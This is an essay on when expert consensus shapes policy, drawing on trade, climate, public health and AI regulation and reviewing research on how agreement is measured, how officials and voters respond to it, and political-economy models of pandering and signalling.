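# When expert consensus shapes policy and when it does not: trade, climate, public health and AI risk

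## What expert consensus is and how it reaches policy

Strong agreement among experts is not enough to predict what a government will do. Economists have agreed for generations that broad tariffs make a country poorer overall, but the United States still raised its tariffs steeply in 1930 and again in 2025. By contrast, governments signed a treaty in 1987 to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while atmospheric scientists were still arguing over what had opened the hole above Antarctica.

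Expert consensus means broad agreement among the people who research a question. Political scientists and sociologists have long studied how such agreement gets into law. Christensen (2020) complained in *Expert knowledge and policymaking* that they work in separate camps that rarely engage with one another. The subject now matters a good deal for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because researchers are warning of serious harm while governments decide how far to regulate.

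### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement by asking experts, counting papers, or convening a panel to write down what a field knows, and each method can give misleading results.

A survey seems the simplest method, but its result depends heavily on who is asked and who answers. In June 2023 Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, asked 20,085 scientists in 12 countries about a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. Even so, only 6,807 (33.9%) replied, which Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) describes as the highest response rate ever for a large global survey of scientists.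 The two-thirds who didn't reply may not share the views of those who did.

Measuring consensus also requires deciding who counts as an expert. Vickers and his team polled broad fields such as physics and health sciences. Critics would rather poll only specialists, but the team answers that a small pool of specialists can become an echo chamber. The team also left out industry scientists, partly because their email addresses are seldom public. In a field where companies do much of the research, that would exclude many of the experts.

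Counting papers avoids the problem of experts who don't respond to surveys, but many papers state no position. The best-known count covers climate change, and Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016) defended it in *Consensus on consensus*. Of 11,944 abstracts, 4,014 took a position on what is causing recent warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans. Powell (2019) complained that people who repeat the figure, sometimes including the researchers who produced it, drop the qualification about "expressing a position". Abstracts attributing warming to humans make up only about a third of all 11,944. The economist Richard Tol at one point calculated the share this way, treating abstracts that stated no position as non-endorsements. Cook and colleagues replied that by the same rule there would be no consensus on plate tectonics.

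Scientists don't restate what their colleagues take for granted, so a paper's silence on a question may mean that the question is settled. It may also mean that the paper was about something else, and counting papers doesn't show which. The climate figure is still credible because other methods give similar results, with six independent studies putting agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90% to 100%. Where nobody has run such cross-checks, a literature count deserves less trust. Literature counts also work badly for narrow questions because, as Vickers and colleagues point out, the exact statement may not appear anywhere in the literature. And they measure what scientists thought over several years, when a government may want to know what they think today.

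Assessment bodies are panels that review the research and publish a joint judgement. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose reports inform climate negotiations. Its authors draft the chapters, and Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* describes how scientists and government representatives then agree the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has agreed to every line probably finds the result harder to disown. But the need for agreement also makes the reports cautious. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson illustrate this with a panel in which most members think the right answer lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can sign "1 to 10", so the panel reports that. They found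 this pattern in the IPCC's treatment of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, and a similar tendency to understate the threat in assessments of acid rain and of ozone.

Overlooking unlikely outcomes does the most damage when those outcomes are the ones worth worrying about. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that policymakers anchor on the IPCC's central estimates and lose sight of the extremes.

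Panels and public letters can also announce agreement too early. Mills (2021), in *Manufacturing Consensus*, an essay in The New Atlantis, discusses a letter that 27 scientists published in *The Lancet* in February 2020. They wrote that experts "overwhelmingly conclude" that the COVID-19 virus had a natural origin, and condemned other suggestions as conspiracy theories. The world had known of the virus for about two months, and the World Health Organization would not begin its inquiry for roughly another year. Many scientists did think a natural origin was more likely, and they may be right. But Mills borrows a fitting distinction from the philosopher Stephen Turner between a "scientific consensus", which is a settled body of theory and method on which researchers build, and a "consensus of scientists", which is a collective opinion that a group produces because a political decision requires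 one. Policy debates mostly have to rely on commissioned opinions of the second kind, which don't carry the authority of settled physics.

To judge how much authority expert consensus should carry, Hulme uses a test from the philosopher Boaz Miller. Under this test, agreement is a sign of knowledge when the people agreeing share standards of evidence, separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. Hulme thinks the IPCC has trouble meeting all three conditions because it spans so many disciplines and picks authors partly by nationality.

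### Agreement about facts and agreement about policy

A factual consensus is agreement among experts about what is true, or what causes what. A policy consensus is agreement about what government should do, and it always rests partly on value judgements.

Physicists agree about how nuclear fission works, for example, but as Mills points out, that does not settle whether reactors are a safe and workable source of energy, where to put them or what to do with the waste. His working paper, *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, lists others who would have a say in a decision to build: engineers, architects, environmental scientists, lawyers, economists, elected officials and local people. A physicist may well favour the reactor, but physics cannot determine how to weigh a small chance of a terrible accident against cleaner or cheaper electricity, and the physicist's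 view depends on that judgment.

Economists who go from saying "tariffs lower national income" to saying "governments should not impose tariffs" are adding a premise, that national income matters more than whatever the tariff protects. Most economists accept that premise, but voters in a steel town might not. People who complain that nobody listens to experts often fail to separate the two statements, so they treat a government that rejected advice as if it had denied a fact.

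The confusion also harms experts. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) reports research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials, but disapproved of experts' role in policy when it went against their own interests and values. The essay argues that better communication would not solve this, because political choices create winners and losers, and people who are about to lose will not feel better for hearing that the choice was scientific.

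### When officials may overrule experts

If policy always involves values, perhaps experts have no grounds for complaint when politicians reject their advice. Voters elect politicians, not economists, to decide who bears which burdens. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) describes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's version of this view, in which citizens choose society's basic aims and the trade-offs between them. Experts help find the means and can rule out proposals that conflict with scientific findings.

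The sociologists Collins and Evans (2019) strongly defend science, but they argue in *Populism and Science* that experts should only ever advise. A government may overrule even a strong consensus, provided it says openly that it is doing so and does not ignore, distort or deny the advice. Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, a mostly unfriendly review of an earlier book by the pair, agrees that a government can coherently accept what the science implies and then do something else because other considerations matter more.

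The objection is right that a government does not fail merely by rejecting expert advice. But it is fair to call the decision a failure in two situations, when officials deny the facts or when they choose a policy that defeats their own stated aim.

A minister could justify closing a country's nuclear reactors in different ways. If the minister says that the public will not accept the risk of an accident, and acknowledges that electricity will become more expensive, the physicists have lost a legitimate argument over values. If the minister says that a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb, the minister is denying established physics. If the minister closes the reactors to cut carbon emissions but burns coal to replace them, the policy fails by the minister's own standard and can't be defended by appealing to values.

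Politicians can evade the test by keeping their aims vague, or by announcing one aim while pursuing another. The test can also show that a policy is self-defeating only where experts agree about what the chosen means will do. Where they disagree, Collins and Evans ask only that a politician who acts on contested evidence should admit that there is a respectable alternative.

### Routes from agreement to policy

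Experts influence policy most directly by persuading officials. Christensen describes how they can do this through an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, tests for what counts as knowledge, values and a policy goal. They can also do it through a profession. Economists in a finance ministry, for example, tend to take their cues from other economists, wherever they work. Few ministers could follow the research itself, and in Christiano's account they don't need to. The economist explains it to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to citizens, though some of the content can be lost at each step.

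Officials also use experts for reasons that have little to do with learning. They cite research to defend a decision already taken, or appoint an adviser to look respectable. Christensen warns that these motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and that an adviser appointed for show may end up with real influence. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce (2023) found that the way officials first pose a problem affects how likely scientists are to get a voice at all. Christensen and Brown (2021) summarise work by Anne Grødem and Jon Hippe, who concluded that politicians with real expertise in a complex issue are the most likely to get a reform through.

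Some fields are better organised than others to present a joint view. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) maps co-authorship among the 300 scientists whom policy documents cite most in each of 23 fields. The maps show a dense core of collaborators in climate modelling and public health, but scattered clusters in data science and AI. Co-authorship does not prove agreement, but scientists in scattered clusters probably find it harder to present a joint view.

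Experts can instead try to persuade voters, who can then press officials. Horizons cites a 68-country study in which large majorities trusted scientists and wanted them more engaged with policy. But Oliver and Pearce found that using science does not by itself make people trust a policy. People trust institutions, leaders and procedures that seem competent, honest and fair.

Party cues further complicate how expert consensus reaches policy. These are signals from party leaders about which side of an issue their supporters should take. Few people have time to study trade economics or atmospheric chemistry, so adopting a trusted politician's view is a sensible shortcut. But once the leaders of rival parties have taken opposite sides, an expert statement starts to sound like it comes from one of the parties. Experiments on officials and voters have tested how well expert statements and party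 cues persuade them.

Elected politicians can delegate a decision to an agency, a committee or a court that does not face voters directly, as many countries do when they let a central bank set interest rates. Horizons argues that such bodies bring expert judgement into government without letting the electoral cycle control it. In return, they owe it to the public to be open about the values behind their advice. Politicians can often take back the decisions they delegate, by changing the law or replacing the body's members, and Horizons points to recent attacks in the United States on the independence of the central bank and of science agencies.

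The last route is to have a measure ready when a crisis comes. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the political agenda. Officials then want to act within weeks, so they use whatever workable measure already exists. Mills observes that political decisions often have to be made long before a scientific consensus can form. Experts who only partly agree but have a draft law ready may therefore influence policy more than experts who agree but have no draft. Officials may also adopt a bad proposal if it is the one available.

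### Who pays, and five questions to ask

Whichever route experts take, those who stand to lose are likely to oppose them. Concentrated costs fall heavily on a few organised groups, who therefore fight the policy. Suppose a tariff takes five dollars a year from each of 100 million households and passes the money to fifty firms. Repeal would cost each firm 10 million dollars a year and save each household only five, so the firms have much more reason to lobby. They could keep the tariff even if every economist supported repeal.

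Five questions draw out what differs from one case to the next.

1. **What exactly did experts agree on?** It may have been a fact, a policy or both, and the evidence for the agreement may be strong or thin.
2. **Who would pay?** Costs spread thinly over everyone provoke less organised resistance than costs that land on one industry.
3. **What could a politician gain by defying them?** One possible gain comes from political signalling, which means choosing a policy for what it tells voters about the politician, apart from what it achieves. Another comes from pandering: following what voters already believe, against one's own better information, in order to be re-elected. Or there may be capture, where a politician or agency serves a narrow interest instead of the public.
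4. **Who held the decision?** It might be a legislature, a president, an agency or a court. In a federal country it might also be a state, unless preemption applies, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same matter.
5. **What happened, and how long did it take?** Experts who get their policy forty years late have won something, but much of the harm they warned of may already have happened.

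## Whether officials and voters respond to expert agreement

Telling politicians or voters what experts think usually changes their minds a little. Researchers have found this often enough to rule out the idea that officials simply ignore evidence. But most of their experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people read a message. A few followed governments long enough to see whether they acted differently, and those results are less encouraging.

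Psychologists disagree about why an expert consensus might fail to persuade people. Some think people are roughly Bayesian: they want to be right, and they update their beliefs according to how strong and how new the evidence is. If so, people who reject the experts' view mostly don't know what experts think, and telling them should work best on those whose beliefs about it were furthest off. Others stress motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their politics or the groups they belong to. In that case, telling people about the consensus should persuade those who already like its implications and do little for everyone else.

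### What officials believe after hearing from experts

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) tested both accounts on 690 state and local policymakers in the United States, almost evenly split between the parties. Some, chosen at random, read a sentence saying that researchers at several universities had concluded, depending on the issue, that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. The needle-exchange finding is awkward for many Republicans, and the rent-control finding is awkward for many Democrats.

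On a 0–100 scale, the sentence moved policy preferences towards the experts' side by 9 points on rent control, 8 on genetically modified food and 4 on needle exchanges, although the last shift could be due to chance. Officials' guesses about how many experts agreed moved somewhat more, by 8 to 14 points. Republicans and Democrats shifted by similar amounts, which supports the Bayesian view. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues later reproduced the results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*.

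These shifts are small compared with the gap between the parties. Among officials who had not read the sentence, Republicans and Democrats stood 29 points apart on both needle exchanges and rent control. If both sides move a few points in the same direction, they end up better informed but about as far apart as before. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that officials knew the facts better than the public did, but their factual beliefs were just as divided by party.

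The case against motivated reasoning is also weaker than it appears. In an appendix, Lee measured only whether officials ended up agreeing with the experts. Officials who did not already agree were more likely to do so when the finding suited their party. On rent control, this works out at about 41% of such Republicans and 6% of such Democrats. Lee interprets this as a sign that officials have partisan motives as well as a wish to be accurate. The sample also overrepresented American local governments in larger and more liberal places.

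The quality of the evidence seems to matter too. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials read either strong evidence (several large studies) or weak evidence (one small study or an anecdote) about policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The one-point increase is larger than the shift Lee found, perhaps because these officials read about actual studies and Lee's read a single sentence.

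### When belief turns into policy

Officials give up very little when they answer a survey. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) went beyond survey answers to examine what officials in Brazil would give up to learn about research, and then what their governments did. Mayors there are directly elected and have a good deal of power over local policy.

In Hjort and colleagues' first experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each official held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could trade some of them for the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses roughly three-tenths of the way towards it. About a quarter did not change their guess, but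 the researchers found no general tendency to discount unwelcome results. Officials paid less attention to sample size than a statistician would. They gave a trial in Colombia less than twice the weight of one in Jamaica, although it had about eleven times as many participants.

The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

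This is probably the best direct evidence that research can change what a government does, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 20 points. It also applies only to mayors who attended, and the average across everyone invited is nearer four points. The researchers had also picked about as easy a policy as they could find. The letters are cheap, mayors wanted the revenue, and the policy was not obviously sensitive. Hjort and colleagues accept that a change of belief might not lead so readily to a costlier or more contentious policy. They also can't rule out that a bare recommendation, without research behind it, would have worked as well.

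Governments often fail to adopt even easy policies. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to government letters and emails. The cities adopted the changes they had tested only 27% of the time, even though the changes cost little and had already cleared any political obstacles. The cities had also helped design the changes, and the evidence came from their own residents.

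How well a change had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Cities adopted 30% of the clear successes and 25% of the changes that had no effect or made things worse. DellaVigna and colleagues report in a policy brief that the researchers and practitioners they asked to forecast these rates had expected 47% and 11%. The groups are small (10 of 33 trials against 4 of 16), so the evidence could have had a moderate effect that the data don't show, though probably not one as large as the forecasters expected.

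Cities were more likely to adopt a change when the trial had reworded a communication they already sent. They kept the new version in 14 of 21 such cases, but continued a newly introduced communication in only 6 of 52. Changing the words in a letter that goes out every month is easy, while a new mailing needs somebody to take charge of it. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help, and the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

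Expert advice can fail even when nobody opposes it. When a government does not follow its experts, it may have rejected their advice, or nobody may have had the job of carrying it out. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which happened, especially in the first few years.

### Which research each party uses

Outside experiments, officials and their staff choose which research to read. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from left- and right-leaning think tanks. Both sides cited more science over the 25 years to 2020, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely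 to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

The parties also cite different research, even on the same subject. Furnas and colleagues compare two reports on the minimum wage, one from the left-leaning Urban Institute and one from the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The first cited several papers on how the gains and losses are distributed, while the second cited almost nothing except work on employment and labour supply. Of the 62 papers they cite, only one appears in both reports. Each institute could cite only research on the consequence it cared about without denying any finding, which is how two parties can both claim to have science on their side.

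Trust may be part of the explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, such as congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. But most American scientists are Democrats, and they may study questions that interest Democrats more, which would give Democrats more research to cite. A citation also doesn't show that the research persuaded anyone.

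A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), looked for research that both sides use. Both sides cited only 6.7% of the papers, compared with about 14% expected if party made no difference. The shared papers cluster in subjects such as public finance, markets and health-care costs, and are scarce on climate, inequality, race and gender. They also tend to be older and more prominent within science, which suggests that the two sides converge on research only after it has had time to accumulate. That would be a disadvantage for experts in a fast-moving field. Computer science had only 20% to 25% of the overlap expected by chance, compared with about half for economics, although the documents studied mostly predate the political argument over frontier AI.

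### What voters do with a consensus

In the largest test on the public, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), researchers recruited 10,527 people online and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, 72% of participants had underestimated that figure, and the average estimate across the whole sample was 12 percentage points too low.

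The message helped correct the mistake, raising people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. It changed their own beliefs about climate change much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, or a move to the 52nd to 54th percentile. It had no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis, did no better. The study used convenience samples rather than representative ones, and about two-thirds of the participants had a university degree.

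This result partly supports each school. The message worked better on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, apparently because they had more to correct. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives simply reject such messages. Psychologists who favour consensus messages call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because they expect it to lead to concern and then to support for action, but most people in this study learned what scientists think without changing their own views very much.

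The best evidence for the motivated-reasoning school is an experiment reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman. They showed American adults a photograph and impressive academic credentials for an invented author, and asked whether the author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Only the author's conclusion varied. People with hierarchical and individualist values were much readier to recognise an expert on climate change when the author thought the risks were low. People with egalitarian and communitarian values did the opposite. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely respect experts and still believe that most of them agree with him, because he doesn't count those who disagree as experts. A stated figure such as 97% is harder to dismiss in this way than a single author, which may be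 why the climate message worked.

Economists start from a weaker position than climate scientists. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* describes Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales's comparison of a panel of prominent economists with the American public, which found an average difference of 35 percentage points. About three-quarters of the public thought "Buy American" policies were good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11% of the economists.

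Telling people about such gaps closes them only partly. In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy questions, and found small to moderate shifts. People responded more when they heard that the same consensus came from a sample of ordinary people. The shifts were also smaller on symbolic issues than on technical ones. On symbolic issues, but not on technical ones, people's trust in economists reinforced what they already thought, as Kahan would predict. Whether people reason like Bayesians or like partisans may therefore depend more on the issue than on the person.

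### From local decisions to national fights

Experts can change private beliefs most easily, because nobody else has to see the change. Public positions are harder to change, since an official may have to explain the change to voters, donors and party colleagues. Laws are harder still, because a law needs a majority to pass and then money and staff to carry out. Most of the experiments tested private beliefs, and the Brazilian one tested a minor administrative decision. None tested whether a national legislator would vote against the party line after hearing from experts.

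Expert agreement probably has less effect in a national party fight. The climate message worked best on people who had not heard it before, and after years of argument almost all legislators have heard what the experts think. Party leaders have usually taken sides by then too. Researchers writing for Good Authority warn that partisan pressure on a subject like vaccines may be stronger than in their own study. More evidence also won't change the vote of a politician who already believes the experts but has electoral reasons to vote the other way.

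The local results probably carry over better to the large part of national policy that never becomes a party fight, such as technical standards, reporting rules and the details agencies fill in after a law passes. Officials there can change their minds without much embarrassment. But even there, the results from the American cities suggest that experts who want a new safety test, for example, will probably do better if they can add it to an inspection an agency already carries out than if the agency has to set up a new one.

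## Why a politician can gain by defying experts

Politicians who privately agree with the experts can still have good reasons to vote against their advice. Voters can't see what politicians believe or whose side they are on, so they judge politicians by what they do, and defying experts sometimes makes the better impression. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of when this happens. In these models, the public can end up with the worse policy even though voters are sensible and politicians are well informed.

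### Following what voters already believe

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a difficult re-election campaign in which his opponent was making an issue of Communist influence. Snyder (2011) recounts how Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they were not a Communist. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. His later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. But polls showed that a frightened public favoured anti-Communist laws.

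Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts model such cases in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). An executive chooses between a popular policy, which voters think is probably right, and an unpopular one. The executive is better informed than the voters, and a competent executive is better informed than an incompetent one. Voters want to keep competent executives but can't observe competence directly. Before they vote, they may or may not learn how the policy turned out.

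Since the popular policy is usually right, an executive who chooses it looks competent. An executive who has learned that it is wrong therefore risks looking incompetent by doing the right thing. If the race is close and voters are unlikely to see the results before the election, pandering is safer. An executive who is far ahead can risk the unpopular policy, and one who is far behind may need it to succeed in order to win. Shotts calls doing the right thing against public opinion "true leadership" in an account by Stanford's business school. The model also allows for a fake version, in which an executive picks a policy that is both unpopular and wrong because defying public opinion can make voters think the executive knows something they don't.

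Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999, and two of their findings fit the model. According to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, presidents whose approval ratings were well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, and presidents followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near.

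Shotts and Scott Ashworth also describe pandering in terms of an uneven burden of proof. Voters re-elect an incumbent who did the popular thing unless events prove it wrong, but they re-elect one who did the unpopular thing only if events prove it right. Good journalism usually reduces pandering, as Snyder explains, but it can also increase it. Politicians who expect journalists to make some mistakes may avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear of unfair criticism. Experts who warn of harms decades away ask politicians to accept the heavier burden, which they have little hope of meeting before the next election.

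### When to take the decision away from politicians

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) asked which decisions elected politicians should make. In their model, voters worry about officials' motives rather than their competence. Most officials share the public's interests, but some want the opposite of what is good for voters. Officials know which of two policies is right, while voters know only which is more likely to be right. An official makes one decision before an election and, if re-elected, another afterwards.

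Suppose that the popular policy is right 60% of the time, that 70% of officials share the public's interests, and that officials simply do what they prefer. Voters who see an official choose the popular policy should then raise their estimate that the official shares their interests from 70% to about 78%. If they see the unpopular policy, they should lower it to about 61%, and they would do better to replace the official. Officials who care more about keeping their jobs than about the decision anticipate this. They all choose the popular policy, whatever they know, so voters learn nothing about them from the choice.

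With the same figures, voters who decided both questions by referendum would get 1.2 out of two right, on average. A politician who panders before the election and acts freely after it would get 1.3 right, and an appointed official who never faces voters would get 1.4. If the popular policy were right 80% of the time, the referendum would do best, with 1.6. The pandering politician never comes first, because pandering produces the voters' own choice without using the politician's knowledge.

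Elections work better when voters see results quickly. Suppose officials value staying in office twice as much as getting their way now. If voters have a better than even chance of learning the result before the election, even officials who don't share the public's interests will choose the right policy. If the chance is below one in four, all officials may pander. Politicians also have less reason to pay for expert research when acting on it could cost them their jobs. So Maskin and Tirole would give technical decisions to judges or appointed civil servants, especially where voters know little and results come slowly.

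But they would leave the most important decisions to elected politicians, who are less likely to pander when their legacy is at stake, and give appointed officials less discretion. That advice is hard to apply to climate policy and AI regulation, which are technical and slow to show results but also very important.

Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate as evidence that elections change officials' behaviour. Besley and Coate found that American states with elected utility regulators have lower electricity prices. This finding fits the theory but doesn't prove pandering. Low prices may be good for voters, or may mean that utilities are investing too little.

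### Defying experts to look honest

Pandering depends on voters being mistaken about the policy. In *A Political Theory of Populism* (2013), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed that politicians can gain from a bad policy even when voters know what they want and would prefer a different policy. They were thinking of Latin America, where populist leaders had won support with policies further to the left than the typical voter seemed to want. Egorov said in Kellogg Insight's *A Populist Paradox* that they were looking for a "rational explanation".

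In their model, some politicians share the typical voter's interests, while others are captured, meaning they secretly serve a rich elite that wants policy further to the right. Voters can't tell the two apart, and they see the policy itself only imperfectly. A moderate policy could come from either kind of politician. Honest politicians dislike a policy well to the left, but captured ones dislike it more, so honest politicians show that they don't serve the elite by going further left than voters would like. Captured politicians who want to stay in office then move left as well. This leftward bias is larger when office is worth more, when the elite's wishes are further from the voters', and when voters think corruption is more likely.

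The paper is about left and right, so applying it to experts requires also assuming that voters see the experts' policy as the one the elite wants. That is plausible, for example, for free trade in a town that has lost its factories.

In a simplified example, half of all politicians are honest, and the other half are captured by an elite that wants the expert policy. Voters accept that the experts are right. Re-election is worth 3 to any politician. Honest politicians lose 1 by defying the experts, because they care about the public and know they are choosing the worse policy. Captured politicians lose 4, because they also lose the elite's money and favours.

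Suppose voters re-elect only politicians who defy the experts. An honest politician gains 3 − 1 = 2 by defying them, and therefore chooses to do so. A captured politician would get 3 − 4 = −1 by defying them, and therefore follows the experts and loses office. Voters are right to take defiance as a sign of honesty, since only honest politicians defy the experts. But this means that every honest politician chooses the worse policy, and only captured politicians follow the experts' advice.

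Voters might do better if they could promise in advance not to reward defiance, but they would have trouble keeping the promise. By election day the policy is already in place, and voters only have to decide whom to trust next. A politician who defied the experts is certainly honest, while an unknown challenger has only a 50% chance of being honest.

The result depends on how much politicians value office:

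| Value of re-election | Honest politician's gain from defying | Captured politician's gain from defying | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Both follow the experts |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | Only the honest politician defies |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Both defy, and voters learn nothing |

The top row might describe a politician close to retirement, or a decision so obscure that it hardly affects votes. In the bottom row, the public gets the worse policy every time and doesn't even find out who is honest.

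If an independent agency makes the decision, politicians can't signal through their choice of policy, though they may still signal in other ways, such as by attacking the agency. Handing over the decision also affects how voters see a politician. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model legislators who weigh that effect, and find that in some conditions an expert agency gives them some plausible deniability.

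Experts need different remedies for pandering and for signalling. If politicians are pandering, experts can help by persuading voters, because the experts' policy then becomes the popular one. In the signalling example, voters already believe the experts, so more persuasion would achieve nothing. Experts would have to show that their policy doesn't belong to the elite, perhaps by finding supporters whom nobody could suspect of serving the elite.

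### When industry wants the experts ignored

Now suppose that captured politicians serve an industry that wants the experts ignored, and that they gain 4 by ignoring them. Honest politicians follow the experts, as they prefer to. Voters who know what the industry wants take this as a sign of independence and re-elect them. Captured politicians could also win re-election by following the experts, but that is worth only 3 to them, so they ignore the experts and lose office. Voters again find out who is honest, but this time the honest politicians choose the better policy.

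This reversal is an inference from the example, and none of the three papers proves it. If re-election were worth 5, captured politicians would follow the experts too. Policy would be better, but voters would learn nothing about who was honest. The reversal also fails if voters don't know what the industry wants, or if the industry persuades them that the experts are working for some other elite.

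A survey in which members of Switzerland's cantonal parliaments rated the credibility of expert statements in the news offers some indirect support. Evidence & Policy Blog's *Big voter is watching you* (2024) reports that members who felt closely watched by their voters were less likely to trust experts who might have a hidden agenda, such as those representing large corporations. But they were more receptive to experts who called for specific policy action. Pressure from voters therefore seems to have made politicians wary of experts who might be serving somebody else, but not of experts in general. Members who feel watched may differ from their colleagues in other ways, though, so the pressure may not be the cause.

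Defying experts on frontier AI could help or hurt a politician, because many leading experts work for the companies that regulation would bind. A politician who heeds their warnings may look independent of the industry to some voters and captured by it to others.

### Whether people really behave like this

Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, had people play politicians and voters for money in a laboratory version of Maskin and Tirole's game. Re-election paid politicians more than getting their preferred policy did, so in theory all of them should have pandered. Voters were more likely to re-elect politicians who chose the popular policy, but they also tended to favour incumbents, which made pandering less rewarding than the theory predicts. Most politicians chose the policy they preferred, even though pandering would have earned them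 more on average.

Woon also let voters give up elections, which would generally have led to better decisions. About half were willing to do so. Many of the others kept elections or preferred to decide for themselves, although both options paid less. Experts who want to move a decision to an independent agency may meet the same reluctance among real voters, even where the agency would serve those voters better.

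The experiment shows that not everyone panders instinctively. But real politicians got their jobs by winning elections, and they presumably notice what wins votes more readily than laboratory volunteers do.

Some theorists doubt that elections lead to pandering. Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024) studied competing candidates who each have some private information about what policies will do. They found that candidates may "anti-pander", relying too heavily on their own information, and that voters would then be better off if candidates pandered a little.

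### Explanations that need no signalling

Politicians also defy experts for simpler reasons. One is lobbying by concentrated interests. A politician may keep a tariff to get donations from the firms it protects, and would rather voters didn't notice. Another is sincere disagreement. Some politicians doubt the experts, while others accept the facts but care more about something else.

Voter ignorance alone can also lead to policy that defies experts, if people elect politicians who share their mistaken beliefs. *Leadership and Pandering* describes politicians who know voters are wrong but go along with them anyway. So does *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024). In its model, politicians know for certain whether climate change is severe, while voters have to judge from news, their own experience and what the candidates' platforms reveal. Voters' beliefs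 are less precise when the issue is more complex.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same decision, and the decision alone won't show which of them mattered. Timing may help, because politicians who pander or signal should do it more as an election approaches and less once they can't run again. Those who sincerely disagree should hold the same view throughout. Publicity is also a clue, because a politician who is signalling needs voters to notice, while a favour to an industry works best in an obscure clause. Morelli and Van Weelden, in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*, add that pandering should be more common on divisive issues, where voters learn more from a politician's choice about whose side the politician is on.

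Researchers can also change what politicians think voters want. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Dutch politicians about whether governments should test policies in randomised trials. When the researchers told the politicians what voters thought, the politicians adjusted their stated opinions to match. Politicians who sincerely disagreed with voters would have had little reason to do that. But some may believe that their job is to carry out voters' wishes, and so have changed their opinions on principle.

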